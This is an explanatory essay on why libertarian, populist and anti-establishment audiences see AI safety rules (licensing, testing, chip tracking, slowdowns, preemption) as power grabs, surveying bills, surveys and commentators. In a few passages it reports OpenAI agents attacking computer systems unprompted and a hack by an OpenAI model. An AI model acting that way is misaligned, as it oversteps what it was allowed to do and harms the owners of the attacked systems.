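# Why anti-establishment audiences read AI safety regulation as a power grab

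## The rules in dispute and the audiences that distrust them

AI safety regulation consists of laws and official policies that aim to stop artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or escaping its developers' control. Most proposals cover only frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. Supporters see such rules as ordinary public protection, but many people who distrust governments, experts and large companies suspect that the rules serve whoever would write or enforce them. The evidence on this dispute, including bills, polls and experiments, comes mostly from the United States.

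### What the rules would do

Proposals to regulate AI give officials very different amounts of power, though people argue about "AI regulation" as if it were one thing. Disclosure rules, which give officials the least power, require a developer to report what it knows about the dangers of its models and what it is doing about them. A June 2026 House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

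Mandatory testing goes further because it requires someone other than the developer to examine a model before people use it. Three bills before Congress in December 2026 differ on who that should be, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explained in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

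Under licensing, a company needs official permission before it trains or releases a model. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. All three bills would also create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Chip tracking applies to the hardware behind frontier models, which need very large numbers of specialised processors. A tracking rule would require manufacturers or sellers to establish where those processors end up. In early December 2026, members of both parties in Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, about the diversion of its chips to China.

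A slowdown limits how fast companies make their models more capable. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the word "pacing". Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that under pacing, companies would keep training their models but take enough time to safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit the growth of capabilities. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further, with a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI.

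Preemption is a federal law or policy that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject. Unlike the other rules in dispute, it restricts governments instead of companies, though it often comes in the same bill as new safety duties. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. One safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September combined an override of state AI laws with a legal duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. A voter who hears of a "federal AI safety bill" may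 therefore be hearing about new rules, the removal of existing ones, or both.

Some of this happens without any statute. In late September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An executive order at the same time made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), so official American documents now often use "SI" instead of "AI". By December, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

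### Anti-establishment orientation

Distrust of the people in charge does not line up neatly with left and right. Political scientists measure it separately as anti-establishment orientation, a tendency to see politics as the people against a corrupt elite. Uscinski, Enders and colleagues measured it in two national surveys for their 2021 paper, *American Politics in Two Dimensions*, one of 2,000 American adults in July and August 2019 and one of 2,023 in March 2020.

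Respondents rated their agreement with eight statements on a five-point scale. Four are about conspiracies, such as the claim that the people who really run the country are unknown to the voters. Three are populist claims that ordinary people's opinions are worth more than those of experts and politicians, that people with many diplomas do not really know what makes the world go round, and that nobody can trust official accounts of events. The last, that politics is "a battle between good and evil", measures what the researchers call Manichean thinking.

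The researchers then ran a factor analysis, a technique for finding the few underlying traits that could account for a pattern of responses, on the answers along with each person's party, ideology and feelings towards the two main parties. Two traits were enough, one covering party, ideology and party feelings and the other covering the eight statements. When the researchers allowed the two traits to correlate, the correlation was only 0.066, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Knowing someone's party therefore barely helps predict how anti-establishment they are. Most respondents were near the middle of the scale, so "anti-establishment audiences" are the upper end of a continuum, not a separate group.

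Being on the left or right does affect whom people suspect. People high on the scale were more likely to believe that the richest one percent control the government and the economy for their own benefit, and also that a "deep state" operates inside the government without oversight. People on the left leaned towards the first belief and people on the right towards the second. In the AI dispute, the corresponding suspects are the companies and the state, and the same general distrust may well feed both accusations.

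Candidates on both the left and the right can draw on anti-establishment sentiment. Uscinski and colleagues measured feelings towards politicians on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They estimated that moving a respondent from the bottom to the top of the anti-establishment scale, with everything else held at the average, raised warmth towards Donald Trump from 35 to 50 and towards Bernie Sanders from 44 to 55. They found no significant link for Joe Biden. Left-right position had a stronger influence on feelings about all three. They theorise that politicians can use suitable rhetoric to "pull" anti-establishment voters towards their own end of the spectrum, but they describe their evidence for this as only suggestive.

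High scorers tended to be younger, poorer and less formally educated, and Black and Hispanic respondents scored slightly higher on average. High scorers also rated somewhat higher on traits such as narcissism and on support for political violence. These correlations are modest (none reaches 0.3), and the scale is not a diagnosis. The researchers list legitimate dissatisfaction as a possible source of a high score, and note that people with the lowest scores may accept official information uncritically and miss real corruption.

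Findings based on this measure have two limitations. The measure relies heavily on conspiracy items, although the main results held when the researchers kept only the populist and Manichean ones. The surveys are also American, date from Trump's first term and contain no questions about AI. They show that distrust exists outside the party divide, but not what distrustful people think about testing or licensing AI models.

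### Populist and libertarian distrust

Populism is the view that politics should express the will of ordinary people against a self-serving elite, and it has left and right forms. Libertarians prioritize individual liberty and want state power kept narrow, whoever holds it. Populists and libertarians may both call an AI licensing office a power grab, but a populist would mean that it serves an elite, and a libertarian that it expands state power.

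Populists object to who holds the power. They see a regulator that answers to AI companies, or to officials who expect jobs there, as another instrument of the elite, but they may welcome the same regulator under someone they trust. In May 2026, Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who attacks tech "broligarchs", joined more than 60 Trump allies in a letter asking the president for mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful AI systems before release, according to Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*. This would effectively be a licensing system. Greg Casar, the Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, also wants federal regulation, but while Bannon would work through the president, Casar wants Congress to write limits on concentrated power and pay regulators to enforce them.

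Libertarians object to the amount of power a regulator holds. Even an honest, competent licensing office decides who may build a piece of software, and the next administration inherits that power. Appointing better officials would not answer this objection, but narrowing the office's powers might. A libertarian could therefore tolerate a weak rule that a populist would find intolerable because they despise the people enforcing it.

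The anti-establishment scale measures the first kind of distrust better than the second, because none of its eight statements is about how much government should do. Someone who wants a minimal state on principle could reject every conspiracy item, and someone who scores near the top could want Washington to break up the AI companies. So findings about anti-establishment voters may not apply to libertarians.

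Preemption is especially awkward for libertarians. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations and would stop states from passing their own AI laws. This would reduce regulation, which suits libertarians, but the federal government would do it by overruling the states.

### From licensing to slowdown, 2023–2026

- **16 May 2023:** Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tells a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models.
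- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order that obliges developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day back in office.
- **July 2025:** The Senate votes 99–1 to strip a bar on state AI laws from a larger bill.
- **22 October 2025:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support, with Bannon among the signatories.
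- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs an executive order that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.
- **June 2026:** Anthropic argues that a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same verifiable conditions, and it does not ask for an immediate pause, as Quartz (2026) reported.
- **23 July 2026:** News breaks of a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, following a hack by an OpenAI model, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.
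- **28 July 2026:** More than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, by the count of Fortune (2026), ask the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei calls for a slower pace, and within nine hours Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorse the idea, in the chronology that Berkowitz (2026) gave in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

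Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He had changed his mind by 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His call for a slowdown came a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

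### Where the parties disagree

Company heads asked for rules at the beginning of this period and again at the end, which is one reason critics keep alleging regulatory capture. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers its regulator or its rules to its own benefit. David Sacks, a former Trump official, said that if the companies did not slow down voluntarily, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season ploy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was also unwilling to trust Amodei to set the pace, but he saw the unregulated race between a few companies as the danger. The central disagreement is therefore whether safety rules would move power to the state, to the largest companies, or away from companies that already have too much of it. Reading the bills can settle part of this, because they specify who may block a model and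 who does the testing.

Politicians and commentators who call AI rules a power grab often claim the support of ordinary distrustful voters, but it is also unclear whether those voters agree with them. Party cues (signals of which party backs a policy) could matter more to these voters than the content of any rule.

People may also doubt that a problem is real because they dislike the proposed remedy, a pattern that psychologists call solution aversion. Safety advocates tend to think about the opposite effect, in which a person who took the risk seriously would accept the remedy. The long dispute over climate policy is the best place to look for solution aversion.

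Critics of emergency powers argue that governments keep them after the emergency and use them for other purposes. Defenders reply that legislatures and courts can take them back. The COVID-19 pandemic tested both claims, and many people formed firm opinions about how experts use authority.

The last disagreement is over practical safeguards. A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and a state-use limit restricts how government may use AI or its new powers to regulate AI. States or courts could also enforce the rules instead of a single federal agency. Libertarians have reason to like all of these. Populists object to who is in charge, so they may care much less about an expiry date than about who runs the office until then.

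## The libertarian case that safety rules concentrate power

Libertarians who oppose AI safety rules make four arguments: large companies will capture the rules, officials will stretch them, enforcement will require surveillance, and enforcement across borders will require something close to a world government. These arguments are independent, so a person can accept the economics of capture but dismiss Peter Thiel's warnings about the Antichrist, the best-known version of the argument about world government.

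### Capture

Public choice economists assume that politicians and officials look after their own interests, as buyers and sellers do. George Stigler applied this idea to regulation in 1971. A rule that keeps out competitors can be worth millions to each of a few companies, so they hire lobbyists and attend every hearing. The same rule may cost each customer a few dollars a year, too little to fight over. Stigler concluded that industries often seek regulation and that agencies end up serving them.

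Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 why such rules can look respectable. Many towns in the American South made liquor shops close on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors were closed. The two groups didn't need to conspire. Politicians could vote for the law to please the bootleggers and defend it in public with the Baptists' moral argument.

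The Civil Aeronautics Board is the standard American example of regulatory capture. From 1938, federal regulators decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares, and in four decades they let no new company join the major carriers. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were exempt from these rules and charged roughly half as much for trips of similar length. Most large airlines fought to keep the system when Congress dismantled it in 1978.

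But the board controlled prices and entry, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handled safety, and Congress left the FAA in place. The example is therefore a stronger argument against a licensing office that can keep companies out of a market than against testing or disclosure rules. Safety agencies can still defer to industry. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people.

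The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists who supported alcohol bans on moral grounds, and the leading AI companies to the bootleggers who profited from those bans. It accepts that many of the advocates are sincere. The companies have a motive to support rules that hold back rivals because competition is fierce: five or six of them have taken turns in the lead, another ten are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. They also understand the technology better than legislators do, so legislators ask them for help drafting the rules. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* calls the result "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats". Nick Gillespie recalled in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that Mark Zuckerberg conceded something similar about social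 media in 2018, when he said that a company as large as Facebook had the resources to follow more rules, while a smaller one might struggle.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety law costs every developer, large or small, $6 million a year in testing, lawyers and reports, and that developers normally keep 20 percent of revenue as profit.

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
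| Annual revenue | $20 million | $10 billion |
| Profit before the law | $4 million | $2 billion |
| Cost of compliance | $6 million | $6 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 30% | 0.06% |
| Profit after the law | −$2 million | $1.994 billion |

The small developer now loses money and will probably close or sell itself. The $6 million cost is minor for the large developer, but at a 20 percent margin it needs $30 million in new sales to earn that back. If the law drives out one rival with $20 million in revenue, the large developer ends up worse off even if it wins all of that rival's customers. If ten such rivals close, it can break even by winning 15 percent of their combined $200 million in revenue. Regulatory capture is therefore most profitable where a company has many smaller competitors close behind it, which is roughly how R Street describes the AI market.

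A law that exempted companies below a certain size, as some enacted laws do, would cost the small developer nothing. The cost may also be far lower than $6 million. From the New World, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, cited an estimate that one federal reporting rule could take a business up to 1,140 hours, or about 28 weeks of one person's work. That would hurt a three-person start-up but would hardly affect a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

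R Street explains why leading developers might have an incentive to shut out rivals, but it gives no example of an AI safety rule that has done so. Companies can also profit from rules that people need, as smoke alarm makers do when the law requires alarms.

### Discretion

Even an agency that no company has captured must decide which models are dangerous, and libertarians doubt that it would limit itself to weapons and hacking. Saying that a model poses a "catastrophic risk" means predicting what it might do or help someone do, so an official who disliked its answers about vaccines or elections could call them a threat to public safety and delay its release.

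American officials already judge the politics of the AI models they buy. The Trump administration's July 2025 plan limited federal contracts to AI systems that officials consider free of "woke" bias (Business Today, 2025). A company that turns down a federal contract can still sell to everyone else, but under a licensing rule, a company refused a license could not release its model at all.

Legislators could narrow the term by listing the harms that count and setting a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. This would rule out most political uses, though someone would still have to estimate whether a model could do that much harm.

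Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, tells his fellow libertarians that officials will take this power with or without a law. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he wrote that the national security agencies will not ignore software that can serve as a weapon. Once they understand what it can do, he fears, they will try to keep it for themselves and whomever they approve of. A law could at least limit them.

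Events in 2026 support Ball. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable for fear that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, then let it return after Anthropic promised extra safeguards. The rules for such models were still informal, and companies usually find an informal power harder to challenge in court than a defined one. Libertarians who defeat a safety bill may therefore leave officials with more discretion than the bill would have allowed.

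### The exchange over "AI Regulation Is Unsafe"

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok granted that AI could threaten humanity and that companies have poor incentives to prevent it, but argued that governments have worse ones. Most victims of a global catastrophe would be foreigners or people not yet born, who can't vote in the next election, while governments do gain from military technology. Tabarrok therefore expects them to hold back civilian AI while they build AI weapons, much as they restricted nuclear power and raced to build bombs.

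Tabarrok also warned that a successful campaign for good rules can produce bad ones. Environmentalists won the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in 1970, which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. By Tabarrok's account, the law now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, so it slows the move away from fossil fuels. He saw the same thing starting to happen with AI at Sam Altman's Senate hearing in 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning that superhuman AI threatened the existence of humanity, then suggested that Altman might have meant its effect on jobs.

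Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, complained that Tabarrok had not engaged with the case for regulation. He wrote that its supporters already know rules often fail or come under industry's control, but think that "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can). He compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it.

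Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, rejected this reasoning. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 percent may accept drastic measures, but Ngo thought those measures carried a significant risk of their own, either because they could lead to totalitarianism or because governments might be worse than companies at making AI safe. The disagreement is partly about probabilities, since the surgery comparison only works if the patient is very likely to die.

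Kokotajlo conceded that he had told Ngo capture was the most likely outcome, and that this had made him question whether his own work was useful. He did not want more AI regulation in general. His minimal proposal was to make companies tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could build AGI in secret. At the other extreme, he suggested a single United Nations project where all AGI research would take place and a diverse group of countries would vote on each major training run.

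When Tabarrok posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called tlevin pointed out that it showed governments regulate badly by default, but its title implied that campaigning for any particular rule does harm. To prove that, Tabarrok would have to show that AI rules are likely to turn out like NEPA rather than like the Clean Air Act or the bans on leaded petrol. Tabarrok answered that people who spread fear of AI lend support to foolish policies along with sensible ones. This is a real drawback, but it has to be weighed against what a specific rule would achieve, which Tabarrok did not attempt.

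The argument resumed in mid-2026, when Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development together. Tabarrok asked what researchers could have learned about making Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models, safe if they had paused in 2023. His comment appears in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a collection of responses by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Amodei shares Tabarrok's doubt about a 2023 pause but now wants a slowdown. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Tabarrok that the plan would let AI reach the level of top human experts before any pause.

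### Licensing, chip tracking and the "global panopticon"

The fear that AI rules would require mass surveillance goes back to the first licensing proposals. In July 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model, the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards and possibly licences for developers. Many of its authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He argued that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee its users will do no harm. In his view, a regulator who insists on a guarantee must keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service such as ChatGPT.

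Howard expected this to concentrate power quickly. The few people with full access could use the model to build better ones, and everyone else who wanted power would try to steal the model or get a job at the company that owned it. The licensing board would decide who could build the technology, which might make its members the most powerful group in the world.

Enforcement would also have to extend to people's home computers. Computer games and AI training use the same kind of processor, so gamers around the world could pool their machines to train an unlicensed model, and Howard thought that only surveillance of all computers could stop them. He wanted governments to regulate how people use AI in risky settings such as medicine, and to leave its development alone.

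Some of the essay's arguments have held up better than others. The largest training run on scattered computers has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten, and it used specialised AI chips. A regulator could therefore watch data centres and ignore gamers, at least for now. Howard also argued that there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1 percent. That looks far too low after the progress of the past three years. His claim that models "don't do anything themselves" is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI agents that attacked computer systems unprompted. He was closer to right about unequal access. By mid-2026 Anthropic had chosen to keep Mythos from the public, though no licensing law required it to.

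*Plan A* revived the dispute because the deal only works if the United States and China each know where the other's AI chips are. Several critics called this an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon", after a prison design in which one guard can watch every inmate. Alexander, who worked on the plan, answered by listing what it would require:

- Chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips would register with the government and submit to inspections.
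- Customers would need permission to resell chips.
- Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and would have to prove that they were running the code they claimed to run.
- The chips would eventually carry software that let either government halt their work.

Alexander compared most of this to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which irritate doctors and pharmacists but have not produced a police state. He guessed that the chip industry would go from about as regulated as the median American industry to among the most regulated 5 percent, and that chip prices would rise by a few percent. Laptops and phones would be exempt, because training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all those in the world. He also pointed out that in January 2026 the Trump administration had quietly made AI chipmakers verify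 their customers' identities and physical security, and that the people who called *Plan A* dystopian had apparently not objected.

American chip-tracking bills have been more modest. In 2025 a House committee considered replacing continuous location checks in the Chip Security Act with periodic ones, according to Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*.

Alexander is convincing about where chips are, but the objection about what people do with them is harder to answer. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that *Plan A* would route AI use through data centres where governments could physically read it. The plan promises that AI companies will not store some consumers' conversations, but that promise would cover at most 100,000 chips' worth of computing. A weaker version would cover another 100 million, and up to 100 billion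 would have no such protection. If every category were full, about 99.9 percent of computing would be unprotected. *Plan A* would also ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, after 2030. If most work and politics come to depend on AI, a government with this access could read nearly everything.

Alexander, one of the plan's authors, replied that it would still work without the open-weight ban and with much more private use, and that surveillance would be worse under the likely alternatives. He admitted that the ban is a real loss of freedom. He added that people already accept a lot of surveillance from their banks, and that OpenAI's staff had debated whether to report a user to the police months before the user carried out a mass shooting in Canada. This is a good answer to people who object only to *Plan A*, but it will not persuade a consistent libertarian,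 who also objects to the bank surveillance.

Ramez Naam, a technologist who called the plan "a recipe for authoritarianism", said he would change his mind if shown evidence that AI could improve very fast and escape control. Mowshowitz noticed that most people who equate chip controls with dictatorship also doubt that superintelligence is coming soon. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks this is the real disagreement. He would side with the plan's critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to the plan's position if he expected superintelligence by 2030. He does not know which to expect. He suggested that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 percent.

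### World government

Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, gave four lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025. They were off the record, according to Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025), but recordings leaked. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) found the lectures "surprisingly libertarian".

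Thiel starts from the biblical warning that the Antichrist will come to power by promising "peace and safety". In his telling, a modern Antichrist would talk constantly about the end of the world, and frightened people would accept a global state that could stop dangerous science. He named Greta Thunberg and two writers on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" because, he said, they argue for such a state. In an earlier interview quoted by The New World, he said the supposed remedy for catastrophe was "a one world state that has real teeth".

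A secular libertarian can make much the same argument. A halt to AI development fails if one capable country refuses to join, so someone must be able to force every country to comply. Nobody can then escape the rule by moving abroad, because it applies everywhere. Thiel thinks part of this system already exists in tax treaties, sanctions and the monitoring of international payments, which he says leave American citizens no way to escape taxation.

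But Thiel is not a typical libertarian. In the same lectures he dismissed "lame libertarian abstractions" and praised the CIA of the 1960s to 1980s for operating as a rogue agency. He also described the United States as the most likely centre of both a world state and the resistance to it.

Thiel has since taken the argument further by repeating the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026 and writing a second essay, with Sam Wolfe, in the religious journal First Things. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observed that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. Thiel's financial interest is a reason for caution, but it does not make him wrong, just as Amodei's stake in Anthropic does not make Amodei wrong about a slowdown. Lichtenberg's more serious criticism is that if regulators are unwitting servants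 of the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular AI rule is well designed.

Thiel's idea of global control has a basis in real proposals. Kokotajlo's United Nations project would have put all AGI research under one international body. *Plan A*, which he published two years later, would spread the research across several countries and perhaps 10 to 15 companies. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* denies that the deal would create a global central planner but concedes that it would involve governments in AI more than they are now. The LessWrong critique makes the opposite complaint, that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between countries and that in one of its scenarios the American and Chinese presidents simply bargain and threaten each other. The plan falls far short of a world state, but under it two governments could still shut down much of the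 world's computing.

### From no new rules to rules for catastrophes

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a libertarian think tank in Washington, wants no AI-specific government apparatus. CEI's *Misalignment by design* argues that fraud, negligence and coercion are already wrongs whether or not someone uses AI to commit them. CEI mainly fears that government will use AI to monitor and classify people on a scale it could never afford before. It therefore opposes AI subsidies and national research plans as well as safety rules, reasoning that a government that pays for AI will try to shape it. It also rejects "preemptive national command-and-control" and would let states compete with different rules. R Street focuses less on state power than on private alternatives, such as insurers and voluntary standards bodies.

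Ball shares most of these instincts. He opposes rules on algorithmic discrimination, misinformation and AI's effects on jobs, as well as pauses and bans. But he supports rules against catastrophic misuse, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power plants. He argues that defence against mass violence is one of the reasons to have a state, and that the market cannot provide enough of it. If someone used an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage, a lawsuit could recover no more than the company was worth, which Ball put at $800 billion. Anthropic would therefore have little financial reason to guard against the other $4.2 trillion. That limit is a problem for CEI, which relies on liability to discipline developers.

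Ball would put private institutions between the state and the AI companies to give officials some control but not too much. He says that most libertarians who fear a state monopoly on AI have instead denied that catastrophic risks exist, which he considers a bad strategy that gains them a little time at best. His own support for safety rules is firmly limited, because by catastrophic risk he means harm that people do with AI. He doubts that AI would turn on humanity by itself, the danger that Kokotajlo and many other safety advocates fear most.

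## The two populist cases: control by government or control by companies

Populists worry more about who will hold the power a safety rule creates than about how much power it creates, and in 2026 American populists gave two opposite answers. Some saw the proposed rules as a scheme by AI companies, their donors and the Democratic Party. Others thought AI investors and their friends in the White House were blocking rules to keep control for themselves. The two camps often sounded alike because both complained about oligarchs and tried to prove their case by tracing money from billionaires to officials.

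### Sacks and the capture charge

David Sacks had been accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture for almost a year before Amodei called for a slowdown. In October 2025, as White House AI "czar", he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. By August 2026, he was saying that Amodei wanted a DMV for AI, a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences, according to Fortune (2026).

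Sacks answered Amodei's September essay within about a day. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for an official approval process and for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Sacks had left his White House job in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers.

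His argument rests on fixed costs, which weigh most on small developers. Anthropic's record only partly fits this argument. The company endorsed SB 53, a 2025 California law on frontier models. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic but not new start-ups. Congress could write a federal approval process without a revenue threshold, so whether the rules would burden small developers more depends on the bill.

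Timothy Carney, a conservative columnist who has long written about big business and big government, thought "capture" was too weak a word. Companies capture rules that someone else wrote, but Carney (2026) argued in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big business already had "custody" of the AI rules because it had fathered them. This may describe what Amodei and Altman asked for in September, but much of the industry has fought regulation hard. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a $100 million political committee that opposes strict safeguards. Mitchell also reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican with her own AI bill, said technology companies contacted her "every single day" to push back on it.

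### Fear as a playbook

David Strom, a columnist at the conservative site HotAir, argues in *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies* (2026) that the September alarm followed a pattern he had seen during COVID. In his account, people who want power frighten the public, take control of the story, expand the government, and then pass money and power to their friends. Urgency is essential, he says, because frightened people stop asking about the details.

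Ann Coulter, another conservative commentator, gave older examples in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* (Coulter, 2026). She recalled that established airlines once warned that competition would make planes fall out of the sky. Congress deregulated the industry anyway, and both fares and fatal crashes fell. Taxi drivers gave similar warnings about Uber. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, sold about half of all American cigarettes when it lobbied for a law that banned free samples, billboards and branded merchandise. New brands needed such marketing more than Marlboro did, and the law became known as the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

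The airline example is weaker than it looks, because the FAA kept regulating safety after Congress deregulated fares and routes. The tobacco example even helps the other side. Philip Morris may well have profited from the law, but people needed it because cigarettes kill hundreds of thousands of Americans every year.

Strom sees "a kernel of truth" in the warnings and worries about people misusing AI, but he considers the chance that it will kill everyone "vanishingly small". His playbook doesn't show whether he is right about those odds, because politicians also respond to real emergencies with fear, haste and new powers. To tell whether the threat is real, people need evidence about the models themselves, such as the attacks that OpenAI's agents carried out without instructions.

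### The midterms

The call for a slowdown came less than two months before the congressional elections. Stone (2026), in *The Democrats Push AI Panic Ahead of the Midterms*, compared it to an "October surprise", a late revelation meant to swing a vote. She pointed out that young Americans are sceptical of AI and that the Democrats needed them to turn out. Strom noted that Barack Obama had called for AI to be the top campaign issue and that Democratic leaders wanted to cancel a recess to write AI laws.

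The Democrats certainly used the issue, and they won both houses on 3 November, but it is uncertain how much AI contributed. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises an article by the technology journalist Casey Newton, lists high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption before the Trump administration's closeness to the technology companies. Voters also approved bans or limits on data centres in at least 38 places, but someone can vote against a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without having an opinion about dangerous models.

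The claim that the alarm was a Democratic election plan also gets dates wrong, which is a bigger problem. Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, connected the claim to Jacob Coxon, the researcher who announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. In The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), Erickson wrote that "within days" Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level AI agency. But Dahlkamp and Brugger's *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (2026) had reported in Politico on 3 September, before Coxon's announcement, that Sanders and Casar were preparing the bill. They unveiled it on 23 September, five days after Erickson's column appeared.

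Democrats took advantage of AI safety as an election issue, as parties do, but they did not create it for November. Republicans also acted on it, at times that make no sense for a Democratic campaign. In May, Steve Bannon and other Trump allies asked for mandatory testing, and in late September Trump signed his safety accord with six AI companies. After the election, members of Congress kept working on AI safety bills, one of which has a Republican co-author.

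### The companies' politics

Mollie Hemingway, editor of the conservative magazine The Federalist, told Fox News that the six or seven leading AI "oligarchs" were "massively aligned with the Democratic Party". She thought they wanted a system of control that would outlast Trump, so that they could censor people and keep competitors out "for decades to come" (LaChance, *Mollie Hemingway*, 2026).

Elon Musk is a counterexample. He was one of Trump's largest donors in 2024, yet he endorsed the slowdown within hours. He spent nearly half a billion dollars on the 2026 elections, according to Newsroom America, and gained almost nothing from it when the Democrats won. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, used to be a Democrat but gave millions to Trump's 2024 campaign after Biden tried to regulate large technology companies.

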